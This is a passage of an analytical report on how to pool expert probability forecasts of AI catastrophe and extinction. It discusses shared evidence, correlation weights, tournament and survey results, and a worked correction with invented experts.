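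When people predict the others' estimates, they know the others will also give half the weight to 1,000. They don't know what the others observed, so they assume those observations will match their own best estimate on average. The average prediction is therefore 1,100, halfway between 1,000 and 1,200.

The estimates average 100 more than the predictions, so the private information supports a higher number than the shared information does. Palley and Soll call their correction pivoting. The most cautious version adds the gap to the average estimate once, which gives 1,300. If we know that people give their private information a weight of one half, we can divide the gap by that weight before adding it, which gives the right answer of 1,400.

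We can also estimate this weight from the answers. In the example, someone whose own estimate is 100 higher than another person's will predict an average that is 50 higher, so the weight is 50/100. Palley and Soll tested pivoting in several studies and found that it could significantly outperform the simple average.

The method is attractive because it needs no track record and nobody has to reveal their evidence. But it depends on people knowing which of their information is shared. If they wrongly assume that others have seen what they have seen, their predictions of others' estimates will be too close to their own estimates, and the correction will be too small.

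The cautious version is also less suited to the probability of a single event, since separate evidence can build up much faster than it does in estimates of a quantity. If our three forecasters each predict that the others will say 20%, the cautious version leaves the forecast at 20%. If they predict an average of 10%, it gives 30%. A forecaster who has moved up from 5% to 20% should never expect the others to average less than 5%, so the most it could give is 35%. With entirely separate evidence, the right answer would be 85%. Their predictions are still useful, because they show whether to move the forecast up or down from 20% even if nobody can agree on the prior.

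## What AI risk forecasters share

How we should pool forecasts depends on how correlated they remain once we know the outcome. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. We can still look at why the organisers picked these forecasters, what the forecasters had read and heard from each other, and how researchers collected their forecasts.

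### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

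Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then joined teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported each group's median forecast. In the rows about AI, "experts" means AI specialists.

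| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The median works well for answers like these. Seven participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which would make the geometric pool zero whatever the others answered. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, so a plain average would depend mostly on the few highest. But the median discards most of the information about how high or low the forecasts are. If every superforecaster above 0.38% had doubled their estimate, the group's median would have stayed the same. It also can't rise to reflect several people having separate evidence for the same conclusion.

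According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other and agree on good forecasts, but few people changed their minds. After months of discussion, the two groups had heard many of the same arguments but still differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI. Most of that gap probably comes from different priors or different readings of the same arguments, not from facts that only one group knew.

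Their track records don't yet show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and they did about equally well overall. More of the tournament's questions resolve by 2030. The organisers hope these will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about existential risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

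### Newer surveys and panels

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Quoting the mean instead of the median therefore roughly triples the reported risk.

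Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone involve even more choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents to this series of surveys gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical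 tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To turn these into one forecast, we would need to know how likely the panelists think each kind of progress is. An earlier LEAP question asked them to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the panelists' own probabilities, then corrected the report after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. Forecasts of what other people will say help estimate overlap, but they can't replace forecasts of the event.

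The 2026 panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. So superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about some harms from AI. Their disagreement with the experts in 2022 was about harm on a scale that no technology has yet caused.

### Estimates that answer different questions

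Suppose someone thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone by 2100 and a further 8% chance of taking permanent control while leaving most people alive. Ignoring risks after 2100, this person should answer 10% to the researcher survey's question but only 2% to the tournament's question about extinction. If we treated these answers as two people's forecasts of the same event, the geometric pool would be 4.5%, which isn't the person's credence in either outcome.

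Two outcomes can also overlap without either containing the other. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would count as a catastrophe in the tournament and in LEAP, but not as extinction or permanent disempowerment in the researcher survey. A peaceful but permanent loss of control would count in the researcher survey but not in the other two. So we can't convert one estimate into another without asking the forecasters more questions.

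The deadlines also differ. The tournament's questions covered the period up to 2100, while the researchers' question had no end date. Another question in the same survey covered only the next 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4%.

These problems are worst for the figures that well-known people give in interviews and posts, often called their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists many of them, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally. It lists 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave that number as the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI, and he gave 22% for an AI takeover. Pooling his 46% with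 other people's estimates of extinction would combine probabilities of different events.

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" The team found far less concern about existential risk than public debate might suggest. But we can't turn the answers into credences, because a researcher could think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still write about misinformation, which is already happening.

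### Common data and arguments

Public measurements of AI progress can change several forecasters' estimates at once. The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts AI progress and wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid development. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them entirely than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

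They name a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the biggest reason for the change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If METR's estimate is too high, all six forecasts will probably be too early. Multiplying the six forecasters' odds would count METR's report six times.

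The six also share methods. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward forecasts for the automation of coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both used the same forecasting model, and most of their reasons were based on METR's data about how long a task AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and the forecasts hardly changed. New kinds of data reduce the dependence on METR, but everyone in the group sees the new data too.

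All these forecasts concern the pace of AI progress, not the chance of a catastrophe. Forecasters have much less data to share about catastrophe, so they rely more on arguments. In the written explanations from the 2026 LEAP panel, both optimists and pessimists accepted that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An argument that the whole panel accepts belongs in the shared prior and should count once. The panelists disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

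### Seeing each other's numbers

Someone who has read a survey of AI researchers may give a forecast close to its median without having any other evidence. If we pool that forecast with the survey, we count the survey twice.

AI systems are an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts.

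Treating the models as independent would give absurd results. If each gave exactly 10%, upco would put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 10²³⁰. Dividing out a shared prior of 5% would instead make catastrophe practically certain, at about 10⁷⁷ to 1. Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Copying doesn't easily explain this rise. It could reflect a better understanding of the subject, but it could also come from differences in training.

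Experts also influence each other through public statements. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that leading figures in the field had publicly backed a colleague's warning. Their support may mean that several experts have examined the evidence and found it alarming. It also makes their next forecasts harder to treat as independent, because each expert now knows what the others think.

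The tournament handled this problem better than most surveys because participants made their first forecasts before any discussion. Those forecasts are the better choice for pooling separate judgements, while the final ones are more useful for learning each participant's most informed view. Even the first forecasts weren't free of outside influence, because people who study existential risk had been reading each other's estimates for years.

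### Who gets asked

Organisers can influence a survey's result by choosing whom to ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University about AI's existential risk, which used nearly the same question as the 2023 researcher survey. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers. Slight differences in wording and advances in AI between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried about the risk.

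The institute once selected people for their opinions on purpose. After the tournament, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, while the skeptical group gave it 0.12%. This was a good way to study a disagreement, but a pool of the 22 forecasts would mean very little:

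| Make-up of the group | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of concerned and skeptical people | 10% | 1.7% |
| Three skeptical people for each concerned person | 5% | 0.5% |

The organisers decided how many people with high and low forecasts to invite, so they would also have decided the pooled forecast. Correlation weights can't correct for this, because they adjust for forecasters whose errors tend to go together, and here the organisers chose people knowing roughly what they would forecast. A high forecast is almost no evidence about the risk if the forecaster was invited for having one.

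Most selection is less deliberate. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell says she ignored an invitation to the researcher survey, as she usually does with such emails. She suspects that junior people and people keen to make their voices heard are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce this sort of bias and compared response rates across groups. This check is useful, but it can't show whether the more worried members of each group were more likely to answer.

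The institute's tournament and LEAP also produced different forecasts, most likely because their panels contained different kinds of experts. Both used the same threshold for a catastrophe. In 2022 the median AI expert in the tournament gave it a 12% chance by 2100. In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave it 10% even if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. AI advanced faster than most people expected between the two surveys, which would normally push the forecasts up.

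### Mistakes in the same direction

Forecasters can also be wrong together because they think in similar ways. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

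Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Adding more panelists would have made the average forecast more stable but not much more accurate.

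Todd's explanation of his mistakes suggests how so many people could make them at once. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress kept to the faster one. Anyone else who made the same compromise would also have underestimated progress, even without reading or talking to Todd.

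Some forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the panel. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. Combining their forecasts with the panel's would have cancelled part of each error. Adding a few forecasters who think differently can improve a pooled forecast more than adding many who think alike.

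Todd's scoring covers AI progress, not catastrophe, but a mistake about progress could easily affect forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid, and a panelist accepted LEAP's median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she gave rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall forecast would be 3.6%. If she should have given it 60%, her forecast should have been 6.8%. Everyone who underestimated progress in the same way would also have underestimated the risk.

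Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right to expect that it would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on both kinds of judgement, so we shouldn't simply raise them all to compensate for the underestimates.

### When one person's answers depend on each other

A different kind of dependence arises when people estimate a risk in steps. The blogger Froolow did this in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), using an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith had divided the risk that AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070 into six steps, from whether it will be possible to build sufficiently capable AI to whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the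 total risk.

Froolow surveyed people interested in AI risk about each of the six steps. In the main analysis, a simulation repeatedly picked an answer for each step separately and multiplied the six answers. The products had an arithmetic mean of 9.6% and a geometric mean of 1.6%. One very low answer at any step makes the product low, which pulls the geometric mean down. The arithmetic mean depends much more on the few runs in which every answer was high.

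If the simulation shows how likely each value of the true risk is, the right average is the arithmetic mean, as it was for the town with two models of its dam. The geometric mean needs a different justification, such as treating the results as opinions of people with the same information. But most of the simulated results aren't anyone's opinion, because they combine different people's answers to different steps.

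This mixing matters because respondents who give one step a high probability often give the others high probabilities too. For example, with two steps and two respondents, one might give both steps 90% and the other might give both 10%.

| How the answers are combined | Possible results | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step picked separately | 81%, 9%, 9%, 1% | 25% | 13% |
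| Each person's answers kept together | 81%, 1% | 41% | 17% |

Picking the estimate for each step separately creates two imaginary respondents who think one step is likely and the other unlikely, a view neither real respondent holds. Each imaginary respondent's overall probability is 9%.

When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together as a check, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The main analysis had therefore made the risk look considerably lower than the respondents thought it was. The gap between the two means remained large, and the check doesn't show which one to use.

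The check also doesn't correct for dependence between people. If every respondent read Carlsmith's report and then gave the same step a probability of 80%, their answers would all depend on that report, whether or not we kept each person's six answers together.

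## A worked correction for AI risk estimates

To correct AI risk estimates for shared evidence, we need each expert's current probability and the probability they would give if they knew only what all the experts know. The difference measures the expert's private evidence, and a weight can then allow for correlation between the experts' private evidence. Dietrich derived the formula for dividing out the priors, and the weight comes from Kahn's model. Combining them is this report's proposal, and it has no track record on real forecasts.

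### The procedure

1. Fix one question, including what counts as the event, the deadline and any assumptions about policy.
2. List the evidence that every expert has, such as published surveys, well-known arguments and public measurements of AI progress.
3. Ask each expert what probability that evidence supports on its own. This is the expert's prior.
4. Ask for the expert's current probability. Both answers must come before the expert sees anyone else's numbers.
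5. Convert both probabilities to odds and divide the current odds by the prior odds. This gives the likelihood ratio of the expert's private evidence.
6. Pool the priors geometrically, with equal weights.
7. Multiply the pooled prior odds by the private likelihood ratios, weighted for correlation.
8. Repeat the calculation with other correlations and priors, and report the range.

For n experts, steps 6 and 7 are:

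pooled odds = (b1 × … × bn)^(1/n) × [(o1/b1) × … × (on/bn)]^w

w = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here b is an expert's prior odds, o is their current odds, and r is the correlation between any two experts' private evidence, given whether the event happens. If r is 0, every private likelihood ratio counts in full, and if r is 1, the priors cancel and the result is the geometric pool of the current estimates.

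Easwaran and colleagues suggest a similar weight but give no formula for it. If you think five colleagues are worth only three independent ones, you can give each a weight of 3/5. With five people, that weight corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17.

The first step matters because "catastrophe" can mean very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is far milder than the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts also gave lower estimates for a future with practical safety measures, so respondents could assume either future if a question doesn't specify policy.

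### Three invented experts

Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and three imaginary experts answer as follows:

| Expert | Prior | Current estimate | Private likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 5.44 |
| B | 5% | 20% | 4.75 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0.47 |

Expert A has moved from odds of 1/49 to 1/9, so A's private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 49/9. Expert C has private evidence against the event, perhaps an unpublished result showing that a safety method works better than outsiders think.

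The geometric pool of the priors is 4.7%, or odds of about 1 to 20.3, and the three likelihood ratios multiply to 12.25. If the private evidence is separate, the pooled odds are 12.25/20.3, or 0.60, a probability of 38%. With a correlation of 0.5, w is 1/2. The prior odds then rise by a factor of 3.5, the square root of 12.25, and the probability is 15%.

| Method | Effective number of experts | Pooled probability |
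|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | 3 | 38% |
| Correlation 0.25 | 2 | 21% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Correlation 0.75 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Correlation 1 (geometric pool of current estimates) | 1 | 10% |
| Upco | – | 0.15% |

Upco's answer is about a thirtieth of the pooled prior, even though the private evidence as a whole favours the event.

The geometric pool is the lowest of the corrected answers here only because the private evidence raised the probability overall. If the evidence had lowered it overall, with the experts moving from 10% to 2%, from 20% to 5% and from 5% to 10%, the geometric pool of their current estimates would be 4.7%, while the corrected answer for separate evidence would be 0.9%.

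An organiser with no information about the correlation could reasonably use 0.5 as a middle figure. For three experts, this means extremizing away from the prior by a factor of 1.5. The same factor is the best worst-case compromise when three estimates of a quantity might rest on either identical or independent signals.

Whether the range is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas rougher figures may be enough to prioritize safety measures. A regulator needs to know the correlation to tell whether this panel's evidence puts the risk above 25%, but not to tell whether it puts the risk above 1%, because every corrected answer is at least 10%.

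### Changing the priors

We can vary the prior in two ways, which move the answer in opposite directions. One is to suppose that the experts misjudged what the shared evidence supports, while keeping their current estimates the same. The table shows the result if everyone's prior odds should have been half or twice as large.

| Experts' prior odds | Pooled prior | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
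|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.4% | 71% | 20% | 10% |
| As reported | 4.7% | 38% | 15% | 10% |
| Twice as large | 9.0% | 13% | 11% | 10% |

Lower priors imply stronger private evidence, so they raise the answer. The priors have a large effect if the private evidence is separate and none if the correlation is 1. Someone who is unsure of both the priors and the correlation should therefore report a range of about 10% to 71% for this panel.

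The other way is to accept the experts' private likelihood ratios but start from a different group prior. A reader who thinks the shared evidence supports only 2% would get 20% with a correlation of 0 and 7% with a correlation of 0.5. A reader who starts from 10% would get 58% and 28%. Here a higher prior gives a higher answer because the strength of the private evidence stays the same.

### Counting evidence again by accident

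An organiser can easily undo the correction by asking for the current estimates too late. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure in which experts make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. The researchers combine only the revised estimates. This is sensible for averaging, but the revised estimates don't suit the formula for separate evidence.

Suppose our three experts tell each other everything, correctly conclude that their separate evidence supports 38%, and all report 38%. If we compare these reports with the old priors and use a correlation of 0, we get 99%, because each expert's private evidence now counts three times. After a full discussion, we should use the geometric pool of the revised estimates, which is 38%. Similarly, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found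 that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing.

Replacing the experts' priors with an outsider's base rate is also a mistake. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of information: what everyone knows, including the decision-maker; what only one expert knows; and what all the experts know but the decision-maker doesn't. The third kind is common because experts often have similar training or use similar models.

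Suppose a minister who knows little about AI thinks the risk is 1% and divides that out of the experts' estimates, instead of the experts' own priors. With a correlation of 0, the result is 93%. The minister has treated everything the experts learned from the same literature as private evidence, which counts it three times. The list in step 2 should therefore cover what the experts all know, even if the organiser has never heard of some of it.

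### Priors that experts can't reconstruct

In the third step, an expert who has worked at an AI company for ten years has to imagine having read only the public material. This is unnatural, and her experience may have changed how she reads that material. Jackson and colleagues note that experts already struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. A prior for an AI catastrophe is even harder to give, because no such catastrophe has happened and the expert has never been in the state of knowledge she has to imagine.

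Some experts will probably give up and repeat their current estimate as their prior. If all three did this, every private likelihood ratio would be 1 and the answer would be 10% whatever the correlation. That failure is fairly safe, since the procedure turns into geometric pooling. It is worse if only some of them do it. If expert C alone gave 5% as both prior and current estimate, the calculation would leave out C's evidence against the event, and the answer for separate evidence would rise from 38% to 50%.

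Experts might also let private evidence affect their priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people disagree only because they have different information. If he was right, priors of 2%, 5% and 10% can't all rest on the same evidence. Dietrich, however, thinks people can read the same information differently. If all three experts had a shared prior of 4.7%, which is the geometric pool of their reported priors, the pooled answers would be the same as before. The dispute therefore matters only if the right shared prior is some distance from 4.7%.

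Experts could use old forecasts instead of memory. *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well AI models think up informative intermediate questions, using data from a forecasting platform. It compares the forecast just before an intermediate question resolves with the forecast afterwards. An expert who keeps dated forecasts could supply similar pairs. But most resolutions are public news, so the changes they cause belong in the shared prior. A pair of dated forecasts measures private evidence only if the expert learned something private between them and nothing else relevant happened.

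The Forecasting Research Institute's project with people who disagreed about AI shows how such pairs can mislead. Over eight weeks, the skeptical group's median for an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These are estimates from before and after the participants read background material and discussed each other's arguments, though they look like priors and current estimates. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments at all.

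Nearly all of the disagreement existed from the start, and some of it came from general assumptions about the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Differences like these belong in the priors, and no correlation weight will resolve them. If neither group had any private evidence, the answer would be the geometric pool of the two priors. For priors of 0.10% and 25%, that is 1.8%, which neither group believes.

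It may be easier to ask about the private evidence directly. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. It then asked which future events would be informative about that risk. An organiser could similarly ask each expert which private evidence has already changed their estimate, and by how much. The organiser could also take the prior from someone else, such as skilled forecasters who have read only the listed material. These forecasters would have no private evidence to forget, although they might misunderstand technical arguments that every expert in the field knows.

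### Separate facts, similar interpretations

Itemised answers also help the organiser correct for shared evidence. Suppose experts A and B each tell the organiser in confidence about the same unpublished test of an AI system, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. The organiser can divide the product of 12.25 by 3 so that the test counts only once. This gives a pooled probability of 17% if the rest of their evidence is separate. Assuming a correlation of about 0.39 would have given the same answer, but nobody could have guessed that number without seeing the lists.

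Experts can have more in common than their lists of facts show. Three experts might each see a different confidential test result but interpret it with the same theory of how AI systems come to pursue harmful goals. If the theory is wrong, all three likelihood ratios will be wrong in the same direction. If each is 1.5 times too large, the true product is 3.6 instead of 12.25, and the right answer for separate evidence is 15% instead of 38%.

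The correlation weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because it allows for correlated random errors and assumes that the experts judge the strength of their evidence correctly on average. A panel drawn from several schools of thought would protect us better than a larger weight, at least if their theories don't share the same mistake.

### A correlation for something that has never happened

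To estimate r directly, we would need forecasts of some catastrophes that happened and some that didn't. No AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't estimate r this way for AI risk. If one caused extinction, nobody would be left to do the calculation.

In other fields, researchers can ask experts questions with known answers. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined every study in a large TU Delft database of expert judgement. Where experts' judgements were correlated, models that allowed for this gave better forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues could fit the weights in their method because they had large datasets on mortgage defaults and defective used cars. These results are a good reason to include a correlation in the formula, but they don't establish its value for AI catastrophe.

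Resolved questions about AI are the obvious substitute, but the four AI benchmark questions that have resolved from the 2022 tournament are far too few to estimate a correlation. They are also related, and all concern how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, so their errors went in the same direction.

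Even a good estimate from such questions might not apply to forecasts of catastrophe. The institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Forecasts of catastrophe must depend partly on judgements that those questions didn't test, such as whether governments would respond in time. People could make independent mistakes about benchmarks and still share a mistake about governments, or the reverse.

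A more detailed model wouldn't necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has 10 pairwise correlations and one with ten parameters has 45. Modellers usually assume independence, which is rarely justified, but modelling the dependence can add new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. A panel of ten experts also has 45 pairs. Using a single r for all of them is crude, but it lets a reader see how much the answer depends on r.

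If the experts' private evidence were almost perfectly correlated and they interpreted it the same way, their likelihood ratios would be almost equal. The ratios are actually 5.44, 4.75 and 0.47, so experts A and C either have different evidence or disagree about what it means. If they disagree about the same evidence, geometric pooling is still a reasonable compromise. Equal ratios wouldn't show that the experts shared evidence, because they could also come from three separate pieces of evidence of the same strength.

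Asking experts to predict each other's answers gives another clue without requiring a track record. Palley and Soll's pivoting method takes the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction and adds it to the average estimate. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding twice the gap. Rilling proves that, for large crowds and under a standard model of shared and private information, this is the largest such correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average.

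Our three experts' estimates average 11.7%. If they predicted that the others would average 8%, Rilling's method would give 19%, about what the formula gives with a correlation of 0.3. The method had a smaller error than the plain average in all twelve of Rilling's experiments, which covered trivia, prices, calorie counts, coin tosses and basketball games. The improvement varied a lot. The typical error fell from 0.319 to 0.238 on one set of trivia questions, but only from 0.434 to 0.431 on early-round basketball games.

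The method suits trivia because someone who knows an obscure fact can often tell that others don't know it. Experts on AI risk are less likely to know which of their reasons are unusual. These crowds also had at least 46 people, so the method's success with them is weak evidence that it would work with a panel of three.

### Published estimates without priors

Most published estimates of AI risk come without priors, so a reader can't use the procedure. Suppose we know only that three experts say 10%, 20% and 5%. If they had a shared prior of 4.7% and separate private evidence, the pooled estimate is 38%. If their shared prior was 20% instead, it is 2.3%. The experts' estimates alone don't tell us whether the correct figure is above or below their geometric pool of 10%.

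Lichtendahl and colleagues use rain in Phoenix, Arizona, to show why the starting point matters. It rains there on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although 40% is closer to 50%.

The best a reader can do is check that the estimates answer the same question, then report their spread and geometric mean. For these three experts, that would be "5% to 20%, with a geometric mean of 10%". For a large survey, the range of the middle 80% or 90% of answers is more useful than the full range, which depends on the two most extreme people. If anyone answers zero, the median can replace the geometric mean. The spread shows how much the experts disagree, but it isn't a confidence interval, since separate evidence could support 38%, well outside that range.

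Multiplying the odds isn't safe, and would give 0.15% for these three experts. Dividing by a guessed prior isn't much safer, because guesses of 4.7% and 20% gave answers that differ by a factor of 16.

Published risks of different events need the same caution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safety measures, and gave five of them more than 10%. If the 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 77%. But rapid progress or weak regulation could make many of them more likely at once. If the others happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the chance of the most likely one, which could be little more than 10%.
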